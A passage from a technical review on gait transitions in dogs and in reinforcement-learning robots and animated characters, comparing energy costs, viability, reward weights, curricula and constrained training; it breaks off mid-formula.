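Animals mostly evolved on ground rougher than a treadmill. In *Longitudinal quasi-static stability predicts changes in dog gait on rough terrain*, Wilshin, Reeve and colleagues (2017) fitted motion sensors to the legs of six fairly large dogs and led them over a sports field and a bumpy field with long grass. They analyzed 371 walking strides, measuring how far each stride's timing lay along the line from an evenly spaced walk to a trot rather than sorting strides into named gaits. On the rough field, all six dogs' timing shifted toward the trot, by about a third of that distance on average. The dogs were still walking, with each foot on the ground for about two thirds of the stride, and differences in speed did not explain the shift.

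The researchers had predicted this from a simple measure of stability. They drew a polygon around the feet on the ground and calculated how far the body's centre of mass was from the polygon's front or back edge. When the feet land in a more trot-like order, diagonal legs support the body during its least stable moments, with one foot ahead of the centre of mass and one behind. The large dogs' usual walk has moments when both supporting feet are on the same side. The calculation treats the dog as standing still at each instant, which is more reasonable for a walk than for a run.

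The prediction succeeded, but Wilshin and colleagues did not measure energy use, and they point out that energy or mechanical stress could also explain the change. Stumbling and recovering take energy, so the walk that uses the least energy may be different on a bumpy field than on a lawn. The rough field also had long grass that hid the ground, so the bumps were not the only difference.

### A robot with separate weights for falling, energy and force

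Experimenters can't remove an animal's drive to save energy to see whether it still changes gait, but they can do this in a robot by changing one line of code. In *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions in learning agile quadrupedal locomotion*, Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024) used a simulated A1, the same model of robot that Fu and colleagues trained, to compare energy and peak force with a third possible reason for changing gait, viability.

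A state is viable if some sequence of actions from it still avoids a fall. A robot can be trotting steadily in a state that is not viable, if it can no longer avoid stepping into a hole and falling. Viability therefore depends on the terrain as well as the gait. Working out exactly which states are viable is usually impractical for a whole robot, so the researchers rewarded forward progress without falling and judged viability afterwards by other measures.

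Their controller gave each leg an oscillator, a repeating clock that moves the foot through its cycle:

θ̇ᵢ = ωᵢ + Σⱼ rⱼ wᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ − φᵢⱼ)

Here θᵢ is leg i's position in its cycle, θ̇ᵢ is how fast that position changes, ωᵢ is the leg's own frequency and rⱼ is the size of leg j's oscillation. The coupling strength wᵢⱼ sets how strongly leg j pulls leg i toward a chosen offset, φᵢⱼ. The policy adjusted the oscillators' frequencies and sizes. On flat ground, the researchers switched the coupling on and chose offsets that produced either a walk or a trot. For the terrain with gaps, they set the coupling to zero and let the policy coordinate the legs without imposed offsets.

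The flat-ground experiment thus compared two prescribed gaits rather than letting the robot choose between them. Near the speed where the energy curves crossed, changing from the walk to the trot improved nearly every measure. At higher speeds the trot used less energy per metre, its strides were more regular, and the body rocked less. To test stability, the researchers pushed the robot sideways with forces from 190 to 400 newtons, roughly 1.6 to 3.4 times its weight, in about 50 seven-second trials at each setting, and recorded the largest force that never made it fall. The robot withstood larger pushes when trotting than when walking. A second estimate of sideways stability also favoured the trot at moderate speeds, but above 1.2 metres per second it got worse while the robot withstood even larger pushes, so at least one of these measures is unreliable for fast trotting.

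Energy use and stability improved together on flat ground, so those results cannot show which one matters. The two changed in opposite directions when the robot had to cross eight gaps, each 14 to 20 centimetres wide, with only 14 centimetres of platform between them. It trotted up to the first gap and then changed to a pronk, with all four feet landing together. Its strides became more regular, but its cost of transport rose from 0.84 to 0.93, and the peak forces on its feet also rose. Restricted to one gait, it crossed only 48 percent of the gaps with a walk, 25 percent with a bound and 13 percent with a trot. A real A1 also changed from a trot to a pronk and back while crossing four gaps of up to 30 centimetres, although it received the gap positions from a matching simulation instead of having to see them.

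Shafiee and colleagues then trained 64 policies, one for each combination of zero, low, medium and high weights on viability, energy and peak force. The low and medium weights were about 10 and 50 percent of the high one.

| Weights on viability, energy, force | Result |
|---|---|
| High, low, low | Crossed 99.25 percent of gaps, the best result |
| Medium, zero, zero | Crossed 98.67 percent, the second best |
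| High, with medium or high energy or high force | Much lower success |
| Low, zero, zero or low | Walked, but stopped before the gaps |
| Low, any other combination | Stood still |
| Zero, any combination | Stood still |

The experiment shows that a robot can learn to cross almost every gap with no weight on energy or force, and that a heavy weight on either prevents it from learning. It does not show that a small weight on energy helps, because the top two results differ by only about 14 crossings out of 2,400. With one policy for each combination, a different seed could easily reverse their order.

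The experiment supports a narrower claim than the researchers' suggestion that viability could be the primary and universal reason for changing gait, with energy secondary. The term they called viability combined a reward for progress with the loss of future reward after a fall. Setting it to zero removed the robot's only incentive to move, so it stood still, which is also viable in front of a gap. The terrain was also bound to make falling the main concern. The researchers note that the pronk suited these gaps, which faced the left and right legs equally, and that other layouts might have produced other gaits.

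A robot that earns reward for progress, and loses it by falling, will change gait on difficult ground even when the new gait takes more energy. This shows that the need to keep moving without falling is enough to cause a gait change. It does not show that horses or dogs change gait for that reason, since they have tendons, muscles that tire and an evolutionary history that the robot lacks.

Researchers can also use robots to test whether Hoyt and Taylor's horses used more energy in their extended gaits because they lacked practice. Shafiee and colleagues trained a walk and a trot over narrow ranges of speed, then lengthened or shortened the strides by hand. Energy use rose more steeply away from the practised speeds than it did in policies trained over a wide range, much as it had in the horses. Lack of practice may therefore explain part of the sharp rise in Hoyt and Taylor's curves.

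### Inferring a cost from behavior

Anyone who sees an animal move can find a cost that the movement minimizes. If x* is a recorded movement, written as a list of joint angles over time, then the cost

C(x) = ‖x − x*‖²

measures how far any other movement x differs from it. The recorded movement scores zero and every other movement scores more, so x* is optimal. The same formula makes a random flail optimal. It explains nothing, because it already contains the answer. A weighted sum of energy, force, irregularity and time is more respectable, but with enough terms and freely adjustable weights it can also fit a great many movements after the fact.

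The gap-crossing robots show that such an inference can easily be wrong, even with a sensible cost. Two of the policies that crossed more than 98 percent of the gaps used less energy per metre after the change of gait, although their reward gave energy a weight of zero. An observer who didn't know the reward might conclude that the robot changed gait to save energy.

A fitted cost is more credible when it predicts choices that weren't used to fit it, especially if a rival cost predicts different ones. McDonald and colleagues' comparison of crouching with steep slopes is a test of this kind, and Wilshin and colleagues propose testing stability against energy and stress in the same way. Baker and colleagues list several risky, untested predictions of the energy account: small children walking beside adults should alternate between walking and running, small dogs on long leashes should mix walking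 with trotting, and people who finish a marathon in five hours should use less energy if they walk part of the way.

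## Robots and animated characters trained with an energy cost

Researchers choose the energy cost used to train a robot, so they know what it is. When they removed it for three different four-legged robots, the robots learned to tap rapidly, bounce or bound. The gaits robots learn with the energy cost in place are much less consistent.

### Characters with a heavy torque penalty

Yu and colleagues wanted animated characters to move naturally without copying recorded movement. Their reward for each time step was

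r = A − w_v |v − v*| − T − 3|y| − w_e ‖a‖

Here A is a bonus for not having fallen, v is the average forward speed over the last two seconds, v* is the target speed, T is a penalty for tilting the head or torso, and y is the sideways distance from a straight path. The last term is the torque penalty, in which ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of squared torques. For a walking two-legged character, A was 4, w_v was 3 and w_e was 0.4.

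Most earlier rewards also penalized effort, but Yu and colleagues observed that designers usually gave the penalty a low weight for fear of disrupting the main task, so it had almost no effect. Yu and colleagues could use a heavier penalty because simulated forces steadied the character and pushed it forward early in training, then faded away.

They also wanted to stop a body with matching left and right sides from limping. For this they added a second quantity for training to minimize, alongside the usual PPO objective:

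L = Σ ‖π(s) − M(π(M(s)))‖²

The sum runs over the states s that the character passes through, π(s) is the set of torques the policy applies in state s, and M swaps left and right. If the policy applies 30 newton-metres at the left knee in one pose but 20 at the right knee in the mirror-image pose, the mismatch adds 100 to the sum. This symmetry loss compares the policy's responses, not the resulting movement, so a character with an uneven load can still move unevenly. For example, a humanoid that carried 10 kilograms in its right hand moved its left side more vigorously to compensate.

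The method worked on four bodies, and the gaits changed with the target speed.

| Body | Lower target speed | Higher target speed |
|---|---|---|
| Biped without a detailed upper body | Walk at 1 m/s | Run at 5 m/s |
| Humanoid | Walk at 1.5 m/s, arms mostly relaxed | Run at 5 m/s, arms swinging |
| Quadruped | Trot at 2 m/s | Trot or gallop at 7 m/s, depending on the seed |
| Hexapod | All six legs at 2 m/s | Front legs lifted, running on the other four at 4 m/s |

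The reward had the same terms at both speeds, although the survival bonus and some torque weights changed. No term was specific to footfalls or arms.

Yu and colleagues compared three versions of the training for the walking biped. Their asymmetry score is the difference between the average torques in the left and right legs, divided by the mean of the two.

| Training | Average torque | Asymmetry |
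|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.01 | 0.015 |
| No symmetry loss | 2.98 | 0.113 |
| Weak torque penalty, no symmetry loss, no helping forces | 5.96 | 0.042 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the biped walked jerkily and used three times as much torque as with the full method. At 0.4, the jerky walk would lose about 1.6 more points per step than the smooth one, as much as missing the target speed by half a metre per second. At 0.1, the difference is only 0.4 points, equivalent to missing it by 0.13 metres per second.

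The weight may not explain the whole difference in torque, because this version also lacked the symmetry loss and the helping forces. With a strong penalty and no helping forces, the characters usually stood still or slowly fell over, leaving no gait to compare. The symmetry loss also reduced torque, by about a third for the walking biped but only 8 percent for the running humanoid.

The gait also depended on motor strength. When Yu and colleagues greatly strengthened the humanoid's legs, it hopped. They report this only as a preliminary observation, but it suggests that torque limits can produce some of the effects that seem to come from the energy cost, since weak legs may be unable to hop whatever the penalty.

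### Walk, trot and bounce on a real robot

Fu and colleagues' reward combined the target-speed, signed-power and survival terms already described with penalties on the squares of the robot's sideways speed and turning rate. They used no symmetry loss or helping forces. They trained a separate policy for the A1 at each of three target speeds, with the same reward weights each time.

The robot walked at 0.375 metres per second, landing its feet one at a time in the order most four-legged animals use. It trotted at 0.9 metres per second. It galloped for a few seconds at 1.5 metres per second, then settled into a pronk-like bounce with all four feet in the air for about half of each cycle. The real A1 used the same footfall patterns without further training. It also kept walking and trotting normally with two half-litre bottles of water strapped to its back, twice the heaviest load used in training.

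In simulation, Fu and colleagues compared the energy used per metre with that of a model predictive controller performing the same three gaits.

| Gait | Learned policy | Model predictive controller | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 30.7 at 0.353 m/s | 87.0 at 0.360 m/s | 65 percent |
| Trot | 41.2 at 0.970 m/s | 77.2 at 0.953 m/s | 47 percent |
| Bounce | 90.7 at 1.439 m/s | 93.9 at 1.482 m/s | 3 percent |

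The controller followed preset footfall patterns, moved each swinging foot along a preset path and was not designed to save energy. Because it was a weak baseline, the large savings at a walk and trot do not show that the learned gaits were close to the best possible. At the highest speed the savings nearly vanished, and the small amount left could be explained by the learned policy moving 3 percent slower.

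### Removing the energy cost or the bumps

Without the energy cost, the simulated robot tapped its feet rapidly at all three target speeds. At the highest speed it also fell off the terrain after four seconds. Fu and colleagues did not consider these gaits usable on the real robot, where such fast joint movements could burn out the motors.

The energy cost alone was not enough either. The successful policies had trained on gently uneven ground. When Fu and colleagues kept the energy cost but made the ground flat, all ten training runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits. A robot doesn't need to lift its feet high on a flat floor, and they found that training on bumps led to higher steps without a separate reward for foot clearance. Varied terrain had also helped the walkers of Heess and colleagues, but it had not made their humanoid's gaits look natural. Together, the two results suggest that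 terrain and an energy cost fix different problems.

As the A1's energy use fell during training, so did five quantities that designers often penalize separately: torque, sudden changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and command size. Fu and colleagues conclude that one energy term can replace all five penalties. Some of this follows by definition, since mechanical power is torque multiplied by joint speed. The fall in foot slip is more informative, although signed power includes the energy lost to friction. But their plot covers only training with the energy cost, and a robot may slip less simply because it is learning to walk. A second curve from training without the cost would show how much of the improvement the cost produced.

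### How much the comparison with sheep proves

Fu and colleagues also compared the real A1's Froude numbers with those at which animals change gait.

| Robot or animal | Walk | Trot | Bounce, canter or gallop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 1.11 |
| Sheep | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Horses | 0.07 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| Dogs | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.73 |

The match with sheep is very close, but it is weak evidence. A Froude number depends only on speed and hip height. Fu and colleagues chose the speeds, and the robot's build largely determined the hip height, so the A1's Froude numbers were nearly fixed before training began. With hips 0.27 metres above the ground, the target speeds give Froude numbers of 0.05, 0.31 and 0.85. The last rose to 1.11, almost exactly the figure for sheep, because the real robot bounced at 1.714 metres per second instead of the target 1.5.

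Training did determine the gait at each speed. A walk, a trot and a bounce appeared in that order even though no reward term described them. But the animal figures describe the speeds at which gait changes, and finding those for the robot would require training at many more than three target speeds.

Later work on a similar robot found a different set of economical gaits. In *AllGaits*, Bellegarda, Shafiee and Ijspeert (2024) trained one policy to perform nine prescribed gaits on a simulated Go1, a Unitree robot about the size of the A1. They measured its energy use at 28 speeds, with 100 combinations of body height, foot clearance and foot position at each speed. Walking was the most economical gait from 0.3 to 0.9 metres per second and pacing from 0.9 to 3, while trotting was never the most economical. They conclude that the robot's most efficient way of moving is more like a giraffe's,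 camel's or elephant's than a dog's or cat's.

*Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports yet another order of gaits. Of four fixed gaits, trotting had the lowest cost of transport at 0.5 and 1 metre per second, and pronking the lowest at 1.5 and 2. This is closer to the A1's switch from trotting to bouncing. At 1.5, though, the difference was only about 3 percent (1.04 for pronking and 1.07 for trotting). A controller that could adjust the gait as the robot moved used 15 to 21 percent less energy than the best fixed gait at each speed.

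Some gaits use such similar amounts of energy that an energy cost barely favors one over another. In *16 Ways to Gallop*, Alqaham, Cheng and Gan (2025) searched for the most economical gallops for a model of the A1. They found no fundamental energy difference between the rotary gallop, in which the footfalls circle the body, and the transverse gallop, in which they cross it diagonally. The number of times the robot was fully airborne in each stride mattered more. The most economical gallops had no airborne phase at lower speeds and two per stride at higher speeds.

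### One policy for every speed

A useful robot has to change speed without loading a new policy. Fu and colleagues first tried training one policy with randomly chosen target speeds and the same reward. It learned only to walk and trot, and it wasted energy by trotting at high speeds. They solved this by having the new policy imitate the three single-speed policies. They phased out the imitation over the first 2,500 rounds of training, then trained for another 2,500 with the reward alone. The resulting policy changed gait smoothly as its target speed changed.

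Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, blamed the reward itself. Power use varies with speed, so a fixed penalty on power tends to suit only a narrow range of speeds. They replaced it with a reward of

exp[−P / (1000|v| + 500|ω|)]

where P is absolute mechanical power, v is forward speed and ω is turning speed. The reward always lies between 0 and 1, and when the robot moves in a straight line it depends on energy per metre. They also kept some terms for safety and smoothness but none for gait.

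With this reward, a single policy for the Go1 used a four-beat walk up to about 0.4 metres per second, a walk with the feet landing in diagonal pairs up to 1.1, and a trot up to 1.7. Above that, it trotted with all four feet briefly in the air between steps. When trained without the energy term, the robot bounced at every speed.

The A1 learned to bounce at high speed with an energy cost, while the Go1 bounced only without one. This may be partly because the two penalties measured effort differently. A bouncing robot brakes hard on landing and then pushes hard to take off. The A1's penalty used signed power, which subtracts the braking from the pushing, while the Go1's used absolute power, which adds them. The A1's formula therefore penalizes bouncing much less. The robots and the other reward terms also differed, and nobody has isolated the formula's effect by changing it alone on one robot.

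*Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Issa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used two networks to control the AlienGo, a larger Unitree robot. One network controlled the joints 50 times a second. The other, trained with an energy reward adapted from Liang and colleagues, adjusted leg timing, body height and other gait settings twice a second. The robot paced at low speeds, used a four-beat walk at moderate ones and trotted at high ones.

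### Energy, hardware limits and a view of the ground

In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) tested the ingredients much more thoroughly, with 12 seeds for most versions of the training. They trained a Unitree Go2 on rough terrain. The reward had one term for matching the commanded velocity and turning speed, and a penalty of 0.008 points per watt of absolute power. The penalty reached that weight gradually during training. The reward had no terms for footfalls, time in the air or foot clearance.

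The policy also received a map of ground heights at 143 points around the robot. Separately from the reward function, training imposed limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, body tilt and abrupt commands. When the robot exceeded a limit, it lost part of its current and future reward, as if the run had some chance of ending at that moment.

Kordos and colleagues then removed or changed one ingredient at a time. In the table, a higher terrain level means harder ground. The last column gives the share of time steps in which a limit was broken, for the limit and joint where this happened most often.

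| Training | Cost of transport | Terrain level | Steps over a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.28 | 3.11 | 0.5 percent |
| No energy cost | 1.18 | 3.72 | 0.9 percent |
| No hardware limits | 1.53 | 2.50 | 53.4 percent |
| No terrain map | Walked too little to measure | 1.40 | 1.4 percent |
| Added rules for air time and foot contact | 0.43 | 2.65 | 0.9 percent |
| Conventional reward with many terms | 0.64 | 3.00 | 13.3 percent |

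The robot bounded when trained without the energy cost. Adding the cost made it trot and use 76 percent less energy than without it, and 56 percent less than with the conventional reward. The added rules for air time and foot contact, which are supposed to make a gait look right, kept the robot bounding despite the energy cost and prevented the more efficient trot.

The bounding version, trained without an energy cost, reached harder terrain in simulation, but the trotting version, trained with one, did better on the real Go2. Both completed all five trials on flat ground. On a course with steps of 10 and 20 centimetres and a downhill ramp, the bounding version failed all five trials and the trotting one succeeded in four. On an uphill ramp followed by a platform, the bounding version succeeded in three of five trials and the trotting one in all five.

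The trials were few, but a further test in simulation suggests a reason for the difference. The bounding robot had no foot on the ground about a quarter of the time, so it had less chance to correct errors in timing. An extra delay of 20 milliseconds in carrying out commands raised its typical speed error from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, while the trotting robot's error rose only from 0.19 to 0.26.

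Without hardware limits, the robot exploited inaccuracies in the simulator and used more energy than the version trained without an energy cost. An energy cost therefore does not protect against a flawed simulator. Without the terrain map, the robot held one front leg far ahead to feel for obstacles. With the map, it lifted its feet about 2.3 centimetres on flat ground and 5.7 on uneven ground, so it spent extra energy mainly where the terrain required it.

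Kordos and colleagues also trained simulated versions of two larger robots, Boston Dynamics' Spot and ANYbotics' ANYmal C. They changed only the hardware limits and the energy weight, which they scaled to each robot's mass. Both robots trotted, with costs of transport of 0.29 and 0.33.

Unlike the A1 and Go1, the Go2 trotted at every commanded speed. Kordos and colleagues suggest this may be because they did not divide power by speed. At low speeds every gait uses little power, so switching to a more efficient one raises the reward only slightly. Dividing by speed makes the same reduction in power raise the reward more at low speeds.

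| Robot | Energy term | Gaits, from slow to fast |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Signed power, separate training for each speed | Walk, trot, bounce |
| Go1 | Absolute power relative to speed | Four-beat walk, diagonal walk, trot, trot with flight |
| AlienGo | Absolute power relative to speed, in a separate gait network | Pace, four-beat walk, trot |
| Go2 | Absolute power | Trot |

All four are Unitree robots with 12 motors and broadly similar builds, so much of the variation in their gaits probably comes from the energy formula, the other reward terms and the training procedure.

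### Economical gaits that training misses

The A1 that kept trotting at high speed had settled on a gait that wasted energy, which its own reward penalized. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, looked for this problem more systematically. They trained a Go1 to use 11 prescribed gaits on seven kinds of terrain, then compared its energy use at four speeds and five levels of difficulty. The trot used the least energy in only about a quarter of the combinations. The walks, the amble (a quicker four-beat gait) and the pace generally used less energy than the trot on easy ground, and bounds and gallops used less when the robot had to cross wide gaps.

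They also trained a policy with the same reward, including its penalty on power, but let it coordinate its legs in any way. In most cases one of the prescribed gaits was more economical, even though the free policy could have used it. Bellegarda and Ijspeert suggest that free learning gets stuck in local optima. But the reward also included terms for steadiness and smoothness, and the free policy usually had the smoothest joint movements. It may therefore have given up some energy efficiency for smoothness because of the reward, not because training failed.

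Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) made a cleaner comparison with a humanoid robot. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, they trained a Unitree G1, which has 29 motorized joints, with a reward that already penalized effort. In some runs, they tilted gravity forward by up to 5 degrees early in training, as if the robot were walking down a gentle slope, and added reward terms that encouraged progress and discouraged motor work. They then removed the tilt and the extra terms for the rest of training.

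Over five seeds, the policies that had started on the virtual slope used 6.8 to 15.2 percent less mechanical energy per metre than the ordinary policies at speeds from 0.5 to 2 metres per second, and they followed the commanded speed just as well. Energy use differed although both groups finished training with the same reward function, including the same effort penalty. On the real G1, energy use was 4.5 percent lower, which was within the variation between trials. It was 16.3 percent lower when both versions also learned from recorded walking.

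## Setting the strength of the energy cost

The path that training took affected how much energy Choi and colleagues' humanoids used. The path matters even more when the energy cost is strong, because every policy starts out unable to walk.

### The standing-still trap

Early in training, a policy uses energy to move long before the movement earns much reward. Suppose the invented body from the discussion of penalty weights can only learn to walk by first staggering, which earns a reward of 0.50 and uses 200 watts.

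| Behavior | Progress reward | Power | Net at λ = 0.0001 | Net at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.40 | 20 W | 0.398 | 0.38 |
| Staggering | 0.50 | 200 W | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Normal walk | 0.98 | 120 W | 0.968 | 0.86 |

At the higher weight, the walk scores more than twice as much as standing still. But going from standing to staggering loses 0.08 points, so training by small improvements leads the policy back to standing. Staggering outscores standing only if λ is below 0.10/180, or about 0.00056. At the lower weight, a policy early in training keeps moving, but the weight is too low for the walk to outscore flailing.

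A body can therefore stand still for two reasons. If λ is above 0.0058, standing still earns the most reward, so better training would not make the body walk. If λ is between 0.00056 and 0.0058, walking earns the most reward, but training fails to find it. A designer can tell the two cases apart by making the task easier for a while and then restoring the original reward and conditions. If the body keeps walking and earns more than it did by standing, the original training had failed to find a better behavior.

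By this test, Yu and colleagues had a learning problem when their characters, trained without helping forces, stood still or slowly fell over. Standing still earned the walking biped at most 1 point per step, because it got 4 points for not having fallen and lost 3 for missing its target speed by 1 metre per second. The walk it learned with helping forces earned about 3.2 points per step after the torque penalty, before small deductions for tilting or straying. It still earned about this much after those forces were removed.

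The slow falls may have a similar explanation. The same biped's running reward gave 7 points for not having fallen, and its target speed climbed to 5 metres per second over the first 2.5 seconds. A character that stood still gained points at first but lost 8 per step once the target reached full speed. A character that toppled slowly collected the early points and ended the run before the losses grew.

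Schumacher and colleagues had the same difficulty with simulated muscles. A large effort penalty made performance collapse early in training, even when the same weight would have produced energy-efficient walking later. They suspect the penalty pushes the muscle signals toward zero before the agent has learned that moving can bring reward.

### Helping forces that fade

Yu and colleagues kept the heavy penalty and made walking easier. They attached an invisible spring and damper to the character's pelvis, which applied approximately these forces:

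- Sideways force: −k₁ (y + 0.1 u)
- Forward force: k₂ (v* − v)

Here y is the distance from the middle of the path, u is the sideways speed, v is the forward speed and v* is the target speed. Both strengths, k₁ and k₂, started at 2,000. If the 50-kilogram biped moved a quarter of a metre per second too slowly, it got a push of about 500 newtons, roughly equal to its weight. It still had to avoid falling forward or backward, but training could focus on doing so with little torque.

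The forces then faded in this order:

1. Train the character with full help and record its average total reward.
2. During each later run, weaken the help in steps, one every 3 seconds.
3. After each update of the policy, check whether the character stays up for at least 6 seconds and earns at least 70 percent of the reward recorded in step 1.
4. If it passes both checks, start the next runs at what was previously the second level of help.
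5. When the forces are close to zero, remove them and train a little longer.

The reward check is there because a character that stood still could pass the balance check and would then lose its help without having learned to walk. Overlapping each stage with the one before keeps the character from meeting completely unfamiliar conditions.

Yu and colleagues also tried an adaptive schedule. It searched for the largest cut in help that left the current policy with at least 60 percent of its original reward, then waited for the policy to recover to 80 percent before cutting again. Both schedules produced symmetric walking and running, but the adaptive one needed about twice as much data.

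Not every kind of help worked. In one version, the character started in a narrow passage whose walls kept it from falling sideways, and the passage gradually widened. The character learned to lean on a wall, and it leaned further as the gap grew, until the walls were too far apart to hold it and it fell. The walls had made leaning a good strategy, and widening the passage gradually did not discourage it. A spring that pulls toward the middle of the path worked better, possibly because it gives less support to a character that is already balanced.

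Training with a virtual treadmill failed even at the easiest stage. Yu and colleagues suspect this was because keeping up with a moving belt was about as hard as walking without help.

### Starting with easier tasks and a smaller body

An agent can get stuck standing even without an effort penalty. In *Bioinspired morphology and task curricula for learning locomotion in bipedal muscle-actuated systems*, Badie, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated person driven by muscles to stand, walk and run. The adult body learned only to stand, both when it trained on all speeds at once and when it progressed from standing to walking at 1.2 metres per second and then to running. An effort penalty probably did not cause these failures, because they mention energy efficiency only as a possible addition to make the gait more natural.

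During the standing stage, the adult body earned more reward than either of two child-sized bodies, but its skill at standing still did not help it start walking. An easier first task helps only if it leads the agent toward the movements it will need later.

Badie and colleagues overcame this problem by starting with the body of a four-year-old and switching to the adult body after 10 million steps. They tried two small bodies of equal mass: a shrunken adult, and one with a child's proportions, with a heavier torso and lighter legs. In ten runs with each, only the child-proportioned body led to an adult that walked and ran at the commanded speeds.

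They traced the advantage to exploration. When they sent random signals to the muscles of one leg, the child's light leg reached more positions and speeds than the adult's or the shrunken adult's. Random attempts early in training were therefore more likely to include something like a step. The schedule also affected the results. The shrunken adult body succeeded in all three runs when each early stage lasted 4 million training steps instead of 2 million, but switching randomly between small and adult bodies did not work.

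### Raising the weight while walking goes well

Schumacher and colleagues changed the penalty weight during training and kept the body and the task the same. Their agent starts with no penalty on muscle activation. The weight rises while the agent walks well and falls when it does not. They measure how well it walks by the speed reward alone, so the effort penalty cannot lower the score that controls the weight.

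After each run, the method updates two running averages. R is the recent average of the total speed reward, and s measures how consistently R has been above a threshold θ:

- R ← 0.8 R + 0.2 × (speed reward from the latest run)
- s ← 0.8 s + 0.2 × (1 if R is above θ, otherwise 0)

It then adjusts the weight λ, or the step size δ by which λ changes, using the value of s from before the latest run:

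| Recent walking | Change |
|---|---|
| R above θ, s above 0.5 | λ ← λ + δ |
| R above θ, s below 0.5 | δ ← 0.9 δ |
| R below θ | λ ← λ − δ |

An earlier version of the work, *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations in High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Models* (Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues, 2023), used a threshold of 1,000 and an initial δ of 0.0009. The algorithm in the 2025 paper has a plus sign in its last row, but the paper's text describes a decrease, and the earlier version has a minus sign there.

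The middle row stops the weight λ from oscillating forever. If λ rises too quickly, the agent stops walking properly, and λ falls until the agent recovers. After R has been below the threshold for a long time, it has to stay above it for four runs before s passes 0.5. Those four runs cut δ by about a third, so λ rises more slowly the next time. With the simpler bodies, δ shrank only once or twice in a whole training run. With the more complex ones, which had 80 or 90 muscles, walking collapsed many times before λ rose slowly enough.

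Changing the weight creates a problem for algorithms that learn from stored experience, because the stored rewards were calculated with an earlier weight. Schumacher and colleagues solved this by subtracting the effort cost, at the current weight, only when the algorithm draws an experience from storage.

In tests with ten seeds, removing the adaptive term raised the agents' muscle activation at the end of training. A constant effort term also produced less human-like movement. The final weight is roughly the highest at which the agent still meets the threshold θ, so choosing θ means deciding how much walking performance to give up for lower effort.

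### A limit in joules

A designer can limit how much energy the robot may use instead of choosing a weight for the energy cost. In *ECO*, Huang and colleagues applied such a limit to BRUCE, a 70-centimetre, 4.8-kilogram humanoid with five motors in each leg. They counted absolute mechanical power and held the arms still. For walking at 0.1 metres per second, the limit was 60 joules over 24 seconds, an average of 2.5 watts.

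Training maximizes

J − λ(E − b)

where J is the expected reward, E is the energy used and b is the limit. The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as a penalty weight that training adjusts by itself:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(E − b))

Here β controls how fast the multiplier λ changes. λ starts at zero, rises while the robot exceeds the energy limit and falls while the robot is under it. (The paper prints a minus sign before β, which would have the opposite effect.) A robot that has learned to stand still can therefore start walking again, because it uses little energy, so λ falls toward zero and the reward for walking dominates again. Unlike Schumacher and colleagues' weight, which rises only when the agent walks well, λ rises whenever energy use is too high, even if the robot is walking badly.

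Huang and colleagues ran ten seeds and found that energy use settled near 60 joules whether β was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. For comparison, they trained ordinary PPO with nine fixed weights from 0.001 to 0.1. In that range, low weights saved no energy and high ones caused falls.

They then compared the methods on the real robot at about 0.12 metres per second, in ten runs of 10 seconds each.

| Controller | Average motor power |
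|---|---|
| ECO | 1.7 W |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 3.9 W |
| Model predictive controller | 9.1 W |

The paper reports that on hardware, PPO used about 2.3 times as much energy as ECO, and the model predictive controller used 6 times as much. Those figures come from cumulative energy curves of single runs, and the averages in the table give ratios of about 2.2 and 5.2. The standard deviation of power on the hardware was about half the average for each controller. The differences were smaller in simulation, where PPO used about 1.4 times as much energy as ECO and the model predictive controller used three to four times as much. ECO withstood sideways and forward pushes about as well as PPO, so using less energy does not seem to have made its balance worse.

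It is less clear why the fixed weights did worse. Once λ settles, ECO maximizes a reward with a nearly fixed energy penalty, much like the baseline. If one of the nine weights was close to the right one, the benefit must have come from starting λ at zero and adjusting it during training. Otherwise, a finer search might have narrowed the gap. Training PPO from the start with the value at which ECO's multiplier settled would help separate these explanations.

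The multiplier also cannot make a gait optimal if no penalty weight does. In the earlier example, where the shuffle earned 0.975 at 60 watts, either flailing or shuffling scored higher than the 120-watt walk at every penalty weight. A 150-watt limit on average power allows the walk, but it also allows a policy that flails in 37.5 percent of its runs and shuffles in the rest. That policy averages 150 watts and earns 0.984, slightly more than the walk's 0.98.

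ECO reduced the energy use of a largely prescribed gait. Its reward had 12 other terms, including targets for a body height of 45 centimetres, a foot clearance of 3 centimetres, and foot contacts that matched a set rhythm. A second constraint limited the asymmetry of the policy's commands, using a measure adapted from Yu and colleagues, and without it the robot walked unnaturally. Within those bounds, the energy limit led to straighter knees, lighter steps and less bobbing.

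The limit still came from trial and error. Huang and colleagues found that a PPO policy used about 100 joules, then tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They chose 60 as the best compromise between energy use and stability, although in a finer search the robot could also walk stably on 50. Faster walking needed higher limits of 70 joules at 0.15 metres per second and 80 at 0.2. Adding limits on foot clearance, foot speed at contact and self-collision made the robot fall sooner, so turning every reward term into a constraint is not an easy way to avoid choosing weights.

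### Low effort as the goal

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles of effort and walking by rewarding low muscle effort and making walking at the right speed a constraint. Their simulated humans earn 1 minus a measure of muscle effort at every time step. Other constraints limit ground force, joint torque and the number of active muscles.

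With that reward and no limits, the best behavior is not to walk at all. This is a badly placed optimum, and no amount of help early in training would cure it. The limits change what is best by shrinking the reward whenever the body breaks them. At each step the method adds up the violations c₁, c₂ and so on and calculates

p = exp[−k(c₁ + c₂ + …)]

The agent then maximizes the expected value of

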